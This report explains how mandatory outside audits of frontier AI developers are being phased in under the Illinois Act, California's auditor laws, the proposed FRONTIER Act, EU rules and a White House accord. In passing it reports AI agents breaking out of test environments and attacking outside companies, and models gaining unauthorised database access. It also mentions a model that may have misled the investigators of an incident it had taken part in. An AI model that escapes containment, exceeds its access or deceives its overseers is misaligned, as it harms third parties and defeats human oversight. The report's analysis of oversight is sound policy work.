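# Introducing mandatory audits of frontier AI developers in stages

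## What is a mandatory audit of a frontier AI developer, and why introduce it in stages?

A mandatory audit of a frontier AI developer is a legally required outside examination of how a company that builds the most capable AI models handles their dangers. It most resembles a financial audit. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require such audits. Large developers that operate there will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, describes this as a real advance on the laws of California and New York, which require developers to disclose and report but not to hire an auditor. Like most governments that have drafted such schemes, Illinois passed the whole law at once but set parts of it to take effect later. This report calls that practice "staging".

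### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

Lawmakers mostly identify a frontier developer by how much computation it uses to train a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines one as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The Act requires audits only of "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. A covered developer is a company subject to a given audit requirement.

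Computing power is a proxy for what legislators worry about. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to define the frontier by performance, so that it includes any system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. This threshold rises as the technology improves, without anyone having to amend a number in a statute. Statutes probably use computing operations and revenue instead because anyone can check a revenue figure, whereas someone has to judge a capability ranking.

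A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A framework sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous in these ways, how the company tests for them, and what it does if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Each developer writes its own framework. Illinois lists ten topics that the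 framework must address, from thresholds to cybersecurity, but doesn't set a required level of safety for any of them.

### Four examinations that go by one name

People use "audit" for at least four different activities, and a good deal of the argument about audits comes from mixing them up.

Illinois requires a compliance audit, in which a private firm checks whether the developer does what the law and its own framework require. The developer chooses and pays the firm, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. Homewood and colleagues, who studied voluntary audits, considered auditors ranging from the Big Four accounting firms to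 specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. For a more ambitious review, they suggest using one of each. They also show that the result depends heavily on whether the auditor reads the framework as it stands, breaks it into separate controls and checks that each one exists, or grades how mature each process is. A framework full of "where appropriate" will pass the first kind of review far more easily than the second.

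A compliance audit can miss a bad framework, because a company that commits itself to little will find it easy to comply. Josephine Schwab argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that the safest course for a developer's lawyers under New York's law is to promise less, since breaking one's own framework is a violation. A compliance audit would not remove that incentive and might strengthen it, because breaches would become easier to find.

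An adequacy assessment is meant to close this gap by having the examiner judge whether the framework itself is good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, would assign this task to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. They would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An earlier draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), had combined compliance and adequacy in a single "audit and assessment". The July text separates them, so that more companies face the compliance audit than the adequacy assessment.

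The weak point of an audit is the standard used to judge the developer. Nobody can yet measure whether the benefits of a general-purpose model outweigh a small chance of disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores published frameworks against its own criteria, but acknowledges that risk-management standards for AI are still in their infancy. A competent assessor using different criteria could rank the same companies differently. An assessor who works only from documents can also give a high score to a framework that the company ignores.

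A technical test examines the model rather than the company. Schwab distinguishes between repeating the developer's own capability measurements, to catch cherry-picking, and attacking the safeguards to see whether they hold. Specialist firms do this work, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues report that these two agencies found problems before release that developers then fixed. However, there is rarely an outside standard for these tests, because the developer usually decides in its framework which results count as dangerous.

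Technical tests can miss a lot. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators worked through the same interface as ordinary customers. Most tests covered a system at a single point in time, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without inviting evaluators back. Testing a model also reveals little about whether the company's safety team can stop a launch. The model's output may also be unreliable evidence. TNW (2026), a technology news site, described an investigation into a security incident in which the company under investigation paid for the work and supplied an AI model that the investigators used as a tool. They could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, because a version of it had taken part in the incident.

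In a government inspection, officials or people acting under their authority check a company's premises, systems or records against the law's requirements. In the European Union's version, according to TNW, a scientific panel with 60 appointees can issue an alert when a general-purpose model presents a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, which activates the European Commission's powers of investigation. Inspections that depend on an alert can miss risks that nobody has noticed.

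Officials also need to understand what they are looking at, and informed people disagree about whether governments should do the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists, so they want private auditors under public supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Five labs is a small caseload, but the same analysis concedes that a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release would be only as strong as the agency's staff and tools allow, which leaves the staffing problem that Brundage and colleagues raise.

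### Where an examination can fall in a model's life

| Point in a model's life | What an outsider can examine | Who requires or proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Whether the framework covers the capabilities that the planned training run may produce (adequacy) | Schwab proposes it, with computing power as the trigger |
| Before internal deployment | The developer's own risk review, before its staff use the model extensively (compliance, adequacy) | Illinois makes the developer describe this review in its framework; the yearly auditor sees it afterwards |
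| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards (technical test) | UK and US government institutes test with the developer's consent |
| At regular intervals | Compliance, or compliance and adequacy together | Illinois requires a yearly compliance audit; the FRONTIER Act would add adequacy reports at least every six months for the largest developers |
| After an incident or alert | Whatever the incident points to (inspection, technical test) | The EU panel's alert opens an investigation; Schwab wants an automatic assessment after a critical incident |

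A yearly compliance audit examines what a company has already done. It can establish that the company skipped a test last spring, but it cannot block the release of a new model. That would require an examination before training, internal deployment or release, and someone with the authority to act on the result.

Internal deployment has the weakest coverage. A company can use a new model for its own research and coding long before any customer sees it, and Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can do harm without being released. Illinois asks large developers for regular summaries of their assessments of this risk, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule, but the developers write these summaries themselves. The FRONTIER Act goes further by including internal use in the IVO's adequacy assessment. The IVO monitors and reports, but a developer does not need its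 approval before first using a model internally.

### The case for starting in steps

The argument for staging is stronger for some of the four examinations than for others, because their standards are not equally unsettled. A compliance auditor can check a developer against its framework as soon as the framework is published. An adequacy assessor needs a view of how much risk is too much, and a technical tester needs tests that measure what they are meant to measure. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned, that the field still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation. Even on compliance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks had been few, partly because standardised external audits do not exist.

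Qualified auditors are scarce too. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article that supports the IVO model, admits that the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs, though a few independent labs are "chipping away" at it. California is building a framework to help businesses find third-party assessors. One specialist told CIO Dive that the framework is a first step towards more required audits.

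An audit of the past year requires companies to have kept a year of records showing who ran which test, who signed off, and what happened when a result came back bad. Homewood and colleagues point out that when this information is scattered across teams, the audit takes longer and costs more. Skadden presents the delay in Illinois as time to build compliance programmes and coordinate them with those for California and New York. But in Illinois the duty to have a framework and the duty to have it audited start on the same day in 2028, so the first auditors will have only a short Illinois record to examine unless companies have kept good files for the other two states.

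Introducing audits in stages also lets regulators learn from the early ones. The Illinois emergency management agency must report to the legislature every year on safety incidents and include any changes to the law that it recommends. An early round of audits would give it evidence for those recommendations. It might show, for instance, that auditors interpret "substantially complied" differently, a problem that would do much less harm if discovered in a trial year than in a lawsuit.

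### The evidence dilemma

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's law, say that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so fast, a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose letting companies design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it, an approach Bommasani and colleagues had outlined the year before. The first law is then partly a way to produce the evidence that a second law will need. A staged audit duty follows the same reasoning but introduces the checking gradually.

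Some critics think the stages come too slowly. Models can cause harm before the transitional period ends, and Singer and colleagues themselves record that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The critics also argue that a transitional period gives incumbents time to shape the standards they will be audited against, because the companies write the frameworks that auditors will later use. Companies also negotiate access with outside evaluators in private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. These early habits become what Brundage and colleagues call "soft law", which affects how much a later regulator can realistically demand.

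The best defense of staging is that a bad audit can be worse than a late one. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security, and a careless company could use a clean report from an unqualified firm to deflect criticism. Other duties can still apply during the transition. Illinois's requirement that developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours has no separate start date, so it applies as soon as the law takes effect. The concern about incumbents is harder to answer, and it calls for a limit on the transition. Schwab would let developers choose their own assessors only while the state builds an accreditation system, and that permission would expire after perhaps 18 months.

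Others argue that any audit mandate is premature. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reports that some industry groups still contest the Illinois audit duty. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of a law that centres on disclosure, but says its value depends on good execution and an up-to-date definition of "frontier". The sceptics have some good arguments. If nobody knows how to measure dangerous capabilities well, an audit requirement may lock today's poor methods into law. Homewood and colleagues also note that some of the cost of a review is the same however small the company. Extending the duty to smaller companies would therefore hurt newcomers most.

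Supporters of a mandate reply that developers' disclosures are only claims until someone checks them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without third-party verification California's law risks covering only egregious cases. Voluntary checks are not enough, because few developers take part and those that do bear costs their rivals avoid. There is also historical evidence against waiting. Brundage and colleagues recall that American drug makers did not need approval before sale until a medicine had killed more than 100 people in 1937. They also note that aviation leaders championed federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought their industry could not grow without them.

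The sceptics' best reply is that compliance audits show whether a company followed its framework, not how dangerous its systems are. A legislature could read a hundred spotless compliance reports and still not know whether the frameworks reduce risk. This is a fair objection, but it is stronger against relying on compliance audits alone than against having them. A competent outsider can already check whether a company kept its own published promises, using methods that other industries use. The charge of prematurity has most force against audits of whether the frameworks are adequate, because the criteria for judging that do not yet exist. Schwab would put the duty to assess adequacy into the statute first and let officials write the minimum criteria afterwards, arguing that the requirement should not wait for the rules.

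## Which audit duties have been enacted, and when do they begin?

As of December 2026, one American law requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed it on July 6, 2026, and the audit duty does not begin until January 1, 2028. California has passed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to use one. New York's law has no audit duty. The European Union already has binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, but it relies on the European Commission to check on them and does not require a yearly private audit.

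### How the start date moved

California could have enacted the first audit duty two years earlier, in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It would have required the largest developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from January 2026. It also called for a "kill switch" to shut models down and clearer legal liability for harm they cause. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the bill divided Silicon Valley, and several of the largest developers fought it fiercely.

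The replacement was Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. One draft still required audits, starting in 2030, but legislators deleted the requirement before passing the bill. Other terms were also unsettled when California Assembly (2025) committee staff analysed the July draft, which let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation and left the size of the penalty blank. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and CalMatters calls it a compromise that settled for transparency instead of regulatory control.

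The 2030 date is odd because audits would have started four years after the rest of the law, far longer than a company needs to organise its files or an agency needs to write guidance. A delay that long mostly leaves the decision to a later legislature, which may have been its purpose. It would have let supporters keep the principle in the bill while assuring opponents that audits were years away. Even with the delay, the audit requirement did not become law.

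Illinois then passed Senate Bill 315, under which the first audit duty begins just under eighteen months after signature. SB 1047 would have allowed a similar wait, since its audits would have begun about sixteen months after the California legislature passed it. Legislators in both states who meant to require audits chose a wait of roughly a year and a half.

### What the Illinois auditor has to check

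The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the safety framework and its related documents. The auditor has no duty to examine compliance with the rules on incident reporting (Section 15), the yearly disclosure statement (Section 18) or whistleblower protection (Section 20). Skadden and another law firm's note, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describe a broader audit, covering the developer's compliance with the whole Act.

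Section 10 still requires substantial work from an auditor, who would check that the framework addresses all ten required topics and that the company does what it promised there. The company must have reviewed the framework within the past year and published any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. For each new or substantially modified model, the company must publish a transparency report no later than the release, with machine-readable summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also have sent the state its summaries of the risks from internal use.

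Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company follows its framework. This is probably the hardest item on the list to check, because the auditor has to compare the company's public statements with its test records and internal messages. If they don't match, the auditor then has to decide whether the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, since the Act excuses statements that were.

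Of these omissions, incident reporting is the most likely to matter. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, someone is hurt, and the company tells the state three weeks later instead of within 72 hours. The delay breaks Section 15, and the Attorney General could sue over it, but the auditor is not required to look for it. The auditor might still find it, because every framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical incidents. If a company's framework promises prompt reporting, a late report breaches the framework and falls within Section 10. A company can avoid this by leaving the promise out.

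The drafters may have intended the Illinois audits to cover more. Section 17 lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of the Illinois rules if that standard meets four conditions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the fourth condition, which California and New York do not have, requires the federal standard to mandate third-party audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois. Under the Illinois General Assembly's wording, the federal audits would have to cover both a developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting, but Illinois's own audits do not clearly have to cover incident reporting. Legislators could fix this by replacing "Section" with "Act" in the audit clause.

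### What the developer must publish and file

The auditor's report must give findings on compliance and internal controls, list everyone who worked on the audit, describe the methods and the information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. These requirements let an outsider judge the auditor as well as the company. For example, a favorable finding is less convincing if the methods section shows that the team read only published documents and interviewed four people.

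Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the agency that administers the Act) and to the Attorney General. The developer may redact whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

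It is unclear whether the Act requires developers to give the state the unredacted report. The Act lets the agency and the Attorney General request access to the report, but the same clause permits the redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to hold one sometimes. If a developer refused to hand it over, the Attorney General might have to sue to see the redacted passages, without yet knowing whether they justified a lawsuit.

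The Act also sets no deadline for completing an audit. From January 2028 a large developer must "annually retain" an auditor, and it has 30 days to publish after receiving the report. A developer could engage an auditor in the first week of 2028 and publish by summer. On a looser reading of the Act, it could also sign the contract in December 2028 and publish nothing until well into 2029. The state agency may therefore have very few audits to draw on for its first yearly report to the legislature, which is due by January 1, 2029.

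### Penalties

A large developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The same limits apply to missing or defective documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring these cases, and the Act creates no private right to sue. Separately, after notice and a hearing, the agency can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file the disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

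These penalties are small for the companies concerned. The smallest developer that the audit duty can cover has just over $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty for skipping its first audit is about 0.2 percent of that, and the share is far smaller for the largest developers. A company determined to keep auditors out could afford the penalty, but it might be deterred by the prospect of a state publicly suing it for hiding how it handles catastrophic risk, at a time when its customers and investors are paying attention to the issue.

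A company can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework, though an unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation. A report that documents such a failure would give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case. The company pays the auditor who collects this evidence, so it has a reason to prefer one who is less thorough.

### Companies that qualify after 2028

If a company becomes a large frontier developer later, its audit duty begins 90 days after it first qualifies. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes "large" on January 1, 2029, and must retain an auditor from April 1. A company that already meets the revenue test but has never trained a frontier model can qualify at any time of year, when its training passes the computing threshold.

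The 90 days apply only to the audit. A newcomer must publish and follow a framework from the day it qualifies, and must have an auditor three months later. That order makes sense because the auditor needs a framework to audit. But three months is much shorter than the year and a half the first group of companies received, and Latham & Watkins advises developers below the thresholds to track their growth and build their compliance systems well in advance.

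### What begins in Illinois in 2027

Lawyers who have summarised the Act disagree about what developers must do during 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the Act takes effect in two stages, with most provisions effective on January 1, 2027. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the framework, transparency reports, incident reports, the disclosure statement and the fees as "beginning January 1, 2028". However, its own list of key points dates the disclosure statement to 2027, so the longer passage may just be loosely written. A developer that relied on that passage would still be a year late with several duties.

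Under Section 99, the Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but two of its duties, the framework in Section 10(a) and the audit in Section 10(d), begin on January 1, 2028. From January 2027, developers must publish transparency reports with new models, report critical incidents within 72 hours, avoid making false statements about risk, and follow the whistleblower rules. Large developers must also file the disclosure statement, pay their share of the agency's costs, and submit summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use.

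Transparency reports depend only partly on the framework. A large developer's report has to summarise risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework, which could justify a later date for that part. But the basic report, which covers matters such as a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, is required of every frontier developer, including those too small to need a framework. So is incident reporting. The need to write a framework first therefore cannot explain the later date for these duties.

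It is unclear what large developers must include in the rest of the report during 2027. Most of them already have a framework because California law requires one. A careful company would summarise the assessments it made under that framework and treat the Illinois duty as met, but a less careful one could leave the summaries out, arguing that no Illinois framework exists yet. Section 25 raises a similar question because it penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" and gives no start date. An aggressive Attorney General might try to apply it to a California framework in 2027, but a court would more likely read it together with Section 10(a) and not apply the penalty until 2028.

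The agency must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a year before the first audits, officials, potential auditors and the public should know which companies will need one. Although the framework duty starts in 2028, nothing in the Act stops the first auditors from also reviewing the transparency reports and internal-use summaries from 2027.

Skadden suggests that developers run a trial audit before the audit duty begins. The Act would not require a company to publish the results of a trial in 2027, so the company could find its weak points in private. However, the ban on false statements already applies, so a company whose trial audit found a serious breach could no longer say in good faith that it was following its framework.

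### California regulates the auditors first

California, by contrast, has started with rules for the auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) and Assembly Bill 1405. SB 813 creates a process for recognising independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the press release *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), the verification organizations assess AI systems for safety and risk, while the registered auditors assess whether systems comply with state law. This resembles the difference between an adequacy assessment and a compliance audit, although both laws cover AI systems in general, not only frontier models.

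Neither law requires developers to hire an independent examiner. CIO Dive notes that businesses could already seek independent testing. The laws give the legislature a pool of examiners to refer to if it later requires audits.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors to apply. Auditors would have used the minimum set to test whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced set to test whether it went substantially beyond them and reflected the best emerging practice. The commission would also have set procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the register. Under the enacted law, an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, instead writes the application requirements, procedures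 and criteria for verification organizations.

Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027 to set up the auditor registry. Accounts of the registry date conflict, partly because the order never uses the word "registry". It refers only to Section 11549.82 of the Government Code, which is in the same part of the code as AB 1405's provisions on auditors, as the March draft in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* shows. A summary of the bill in CalMatters' legislative database gives January 1, 2029, the deadline before the order. Newsom said he had moved the oversight of auditors up "by a full year", as quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive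 Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. This fits the order, which moved the deadline up by thirteen months.

The new date falls one month before Illinois first requires developers to have an auditor. Illinois does not require auditors to register in California, and the two states do not seem to have coordinated. Still, a San Francisco developer looking for a firm that Illinois would accept as competent may well start with California's list.

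### The order and the November report

Newsom can order state agencies to work faster, but he needs the legislature to impose new duties on private companies. His order therefore also asked for recommendations on changing the law, due by November 16, 2026. It named four possible changes. Large developers might have to let verification organizations work and carry out periodic audits inside their labs. Companies might need independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments they already file. Frontier models might need a kill switch, which a verification organization would test regularly. The definition of a reportable incident might also expand to include more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

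That last idea came from the summer's events, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. CalMatters reported that California's existing definition requires developers to report only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. It also reported that some of the ideas, including the kill switch, came from the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

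The California governor's press release and his order differ on the second idea. In the release, his office said the state was considering having independent third parties write frontier companies' safety plans. The order raises only the question of whether someone should verify those plans, under standards that a verification organization considers adequate. This is a large difference, because if the same kind of organization wrote the plans and then verified them, it would be checking its own work.

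The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards instead of letting companies define safety for themselves. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency, and could cap "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

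CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license verification organizations and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning examiners to companies directly. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

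This would be much more demanding than Illinois's yearly compliance audit. The examiner would be involved before a model was finished and would apply the state's rules, so a company could no longer make its audit easier by promising little.

None of the report's proposals is law, and the report came without a bill. CalMatters noted that legislators could introduce new bills once they returned to Sacramento on December 7, 2026. Newsom had earlier suggested a special session on the subject. Any bill that goes through the normal process will reach his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. During his campaign, Becerra supported one of the report's smaller proposals, public funding for a state computing cluster called CalCompute. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, unless legislators chose another date. Even if California moves quickly, its first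 compulsory audits are unlikely to come before those in Illinois, and they could easily come later if the legislature gives companies time to prepare.

### New York, the European Union and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the first Illinois duties, but it does not require audits. It requires large developers to publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours and file a disclosure statement every two years. Confusion about this arises because both New York and California require a developer's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment. A company could meet it with a modest description of occasional outside testing.

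Under the European Union's AI Act, the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission did not gain the power to enforce them, including through fines, until August 2026. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In Illinois, by contrast, the Attorney General can seek penalties from the day a duty starts, and the state's Act makes no exception for old models.

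The European approach gives companies a period when mistakes carry little penalty, and it gives the regulator a year to hire staff. But companies can treat the duties as optional until the second date. The extra time for older models matters less than it appears to, because frontier developers replace their models so often that, by August 2027, few people will be using a leading model from before August 2025. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and lets the Commission investigate, but unlike the Illinois law, it does not require providers to hire a private auditor each year.

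The federal approach is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms resemble the Illinois scheme and could produce outside audits sooner, since the companies need not wait until 2028. But no one can enforce the accord in court, so a company that dismissed its auditor after a critical report would be breaking only a promise to the President.

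The Accord is also unlikely to release anyone from the Illinois audit, because a federal document can replace the Illinois rules only if it requires independent audits, and the Accord is voluntary. A federal statute like the FRONTIER Act might qualify if Congress passed one. Two months before the Accord, Latham & Watkins wrote that a federal framework with audits, incident reporting and risk assessments could satisfy the Illinois conditions. At that point the federal government had only a voluntary review process for new models, which Trump had created by executive order in June.

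The table gives the dates that stand as of December 2026. Only one row contains a compulsory yearly audit.

| Date | Place | What begins | Compulsory outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | European Union | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | No |
| January 1, 2026 | California | SB 53: frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | No |
| August 2026 | European Union | Commission enforcement of those duties | No, but the Commission can investigate |
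| September 29, 2026 | United States | White House Accord signed | No, voluntary |
| January 1, 2027 | New York | RAISE Act | No |
| January 1, 2027 | Illinois | Transparency reports, incident reports, disclosure statements, whistleblower rules, summaries of internal-use risk | No |
| May 1, 2027 | California | Deadline for the criteria for independent verification organizations (SB 813, as moved by Order N-9-26) | No |
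| August 2027 | European Union | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 | No |
| December 1, 2027 | California | Deadline for the auditor registry (AB 1405, as moved by Order N-9-26) | No |
| January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later | Illinois | Yearly audit; the framework duty starts on January 1, 2028 without the 90 days | Yes |
| January 1, 2029 | Illinois | Deadline for the state agency's first report to the legislature | No |

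## In what order can duties, companies and examiners be brought in?

A legislature that eventually wants outside audits can phase in requirements in several ways. It can make companies publish and report before anyone audits them, put the heavier duties only on the biggest companies at first, require shallow examinations before deep ones, or have government staff do the examining until private firms are ready. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act stages both the duties and the companies, with specific dates and dollar thresholds.

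The bill is unlikely to pass in that form. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, among others. In September he still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By December 1 his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico story summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when every unpassed bill lapses and has to be reintroduced.

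Trahan released an outline of her changes on November 19 but had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, another Democrat, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The White House remains Republican, and the scope and timing of any federal law are uncertain, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

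### Publish, then report, then face an auditor

The FRONTIER Act brings in most duties at about the time a company could first perform them. A developer can write a transparency report without anyone's help, so that duty has no start date and would bind as soon as the bill became law. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have to publish a report by the day it deployed a new or substantially modified model. Developers can't report incidents until there is a channel for receiving the reports, so the bill gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set up a confidential one. Once the channel exists, developers would have to use it to report any critical incident within 72 hours.

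The Under Secretary has the same 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers must publish a framework and start following it within a year of enactment, which leaves them about six months to adapt their existing frameworks to the federal rules. Their deadline does not move if the rules come out late.

The compliance audit starts on the same day as the framework, as in Illinois, so the first auditors would have few records to examine. Starting the audit six or twelve months later would fix this with little downside. A developer and its auditor could also schedule most of the work for later in the year, since the developer only has to "retain" the auditor by the deadline.

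The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The section granting this power also has no start date, so the Secretary could use it on the first day, a year before developers had to be audited. Until the audits began, the Secretary would have to learn of the danger from incident reports, insiders or the government's own tests.

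### Which companies carry which duties

The bill has two tiers above the ordinary frontier developer. "Large" developers need a compliance audit, and "very large" developers also need a continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO. The table compares both tiers with the Illinois threshold and the one in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal blueprint that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026.

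| Scheme | Training compute | Money | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, large developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |
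| ARI blueprint, covered developer | At least 10^26 operations | At least $100 million spent on training AI models | Past year |

The revenue test for the FRONTIER Act's lower tier is very easy to meet, at $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year. For most companies, coverage therefore depends on the spending test. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI and has $100 million in annual revenue would need an audit under this bill but not under the Illinois law.

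But a company has to pass both tests, so some developers of frontier models are left out. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion from investors, trains a frontier model and sells nothing. If neither it nor any affiliate has revenue, it falls outside both tiers. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would need no framework or auditor, and if it never deployed the model, it would not need a transparency report either. Companies that keep powerful models entirely in-house are among those outsiders would most want examined. ARI's threshold would cover this laboratory because it counts only compute and spending.

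The FRONTIER Act does not bring in smaller companies later, as staging by size usually does. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them, which can release companies from the scheme but cannot add smaller ones. A change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to obligations that arise after that. ARI expects more efficient training to let models built with less compute match today's frontier models. If that is right, a threshold that can only rise will miss dangerous models over time. ARI wants the regulator to adjust the compute figure on a fixed cycle and later replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

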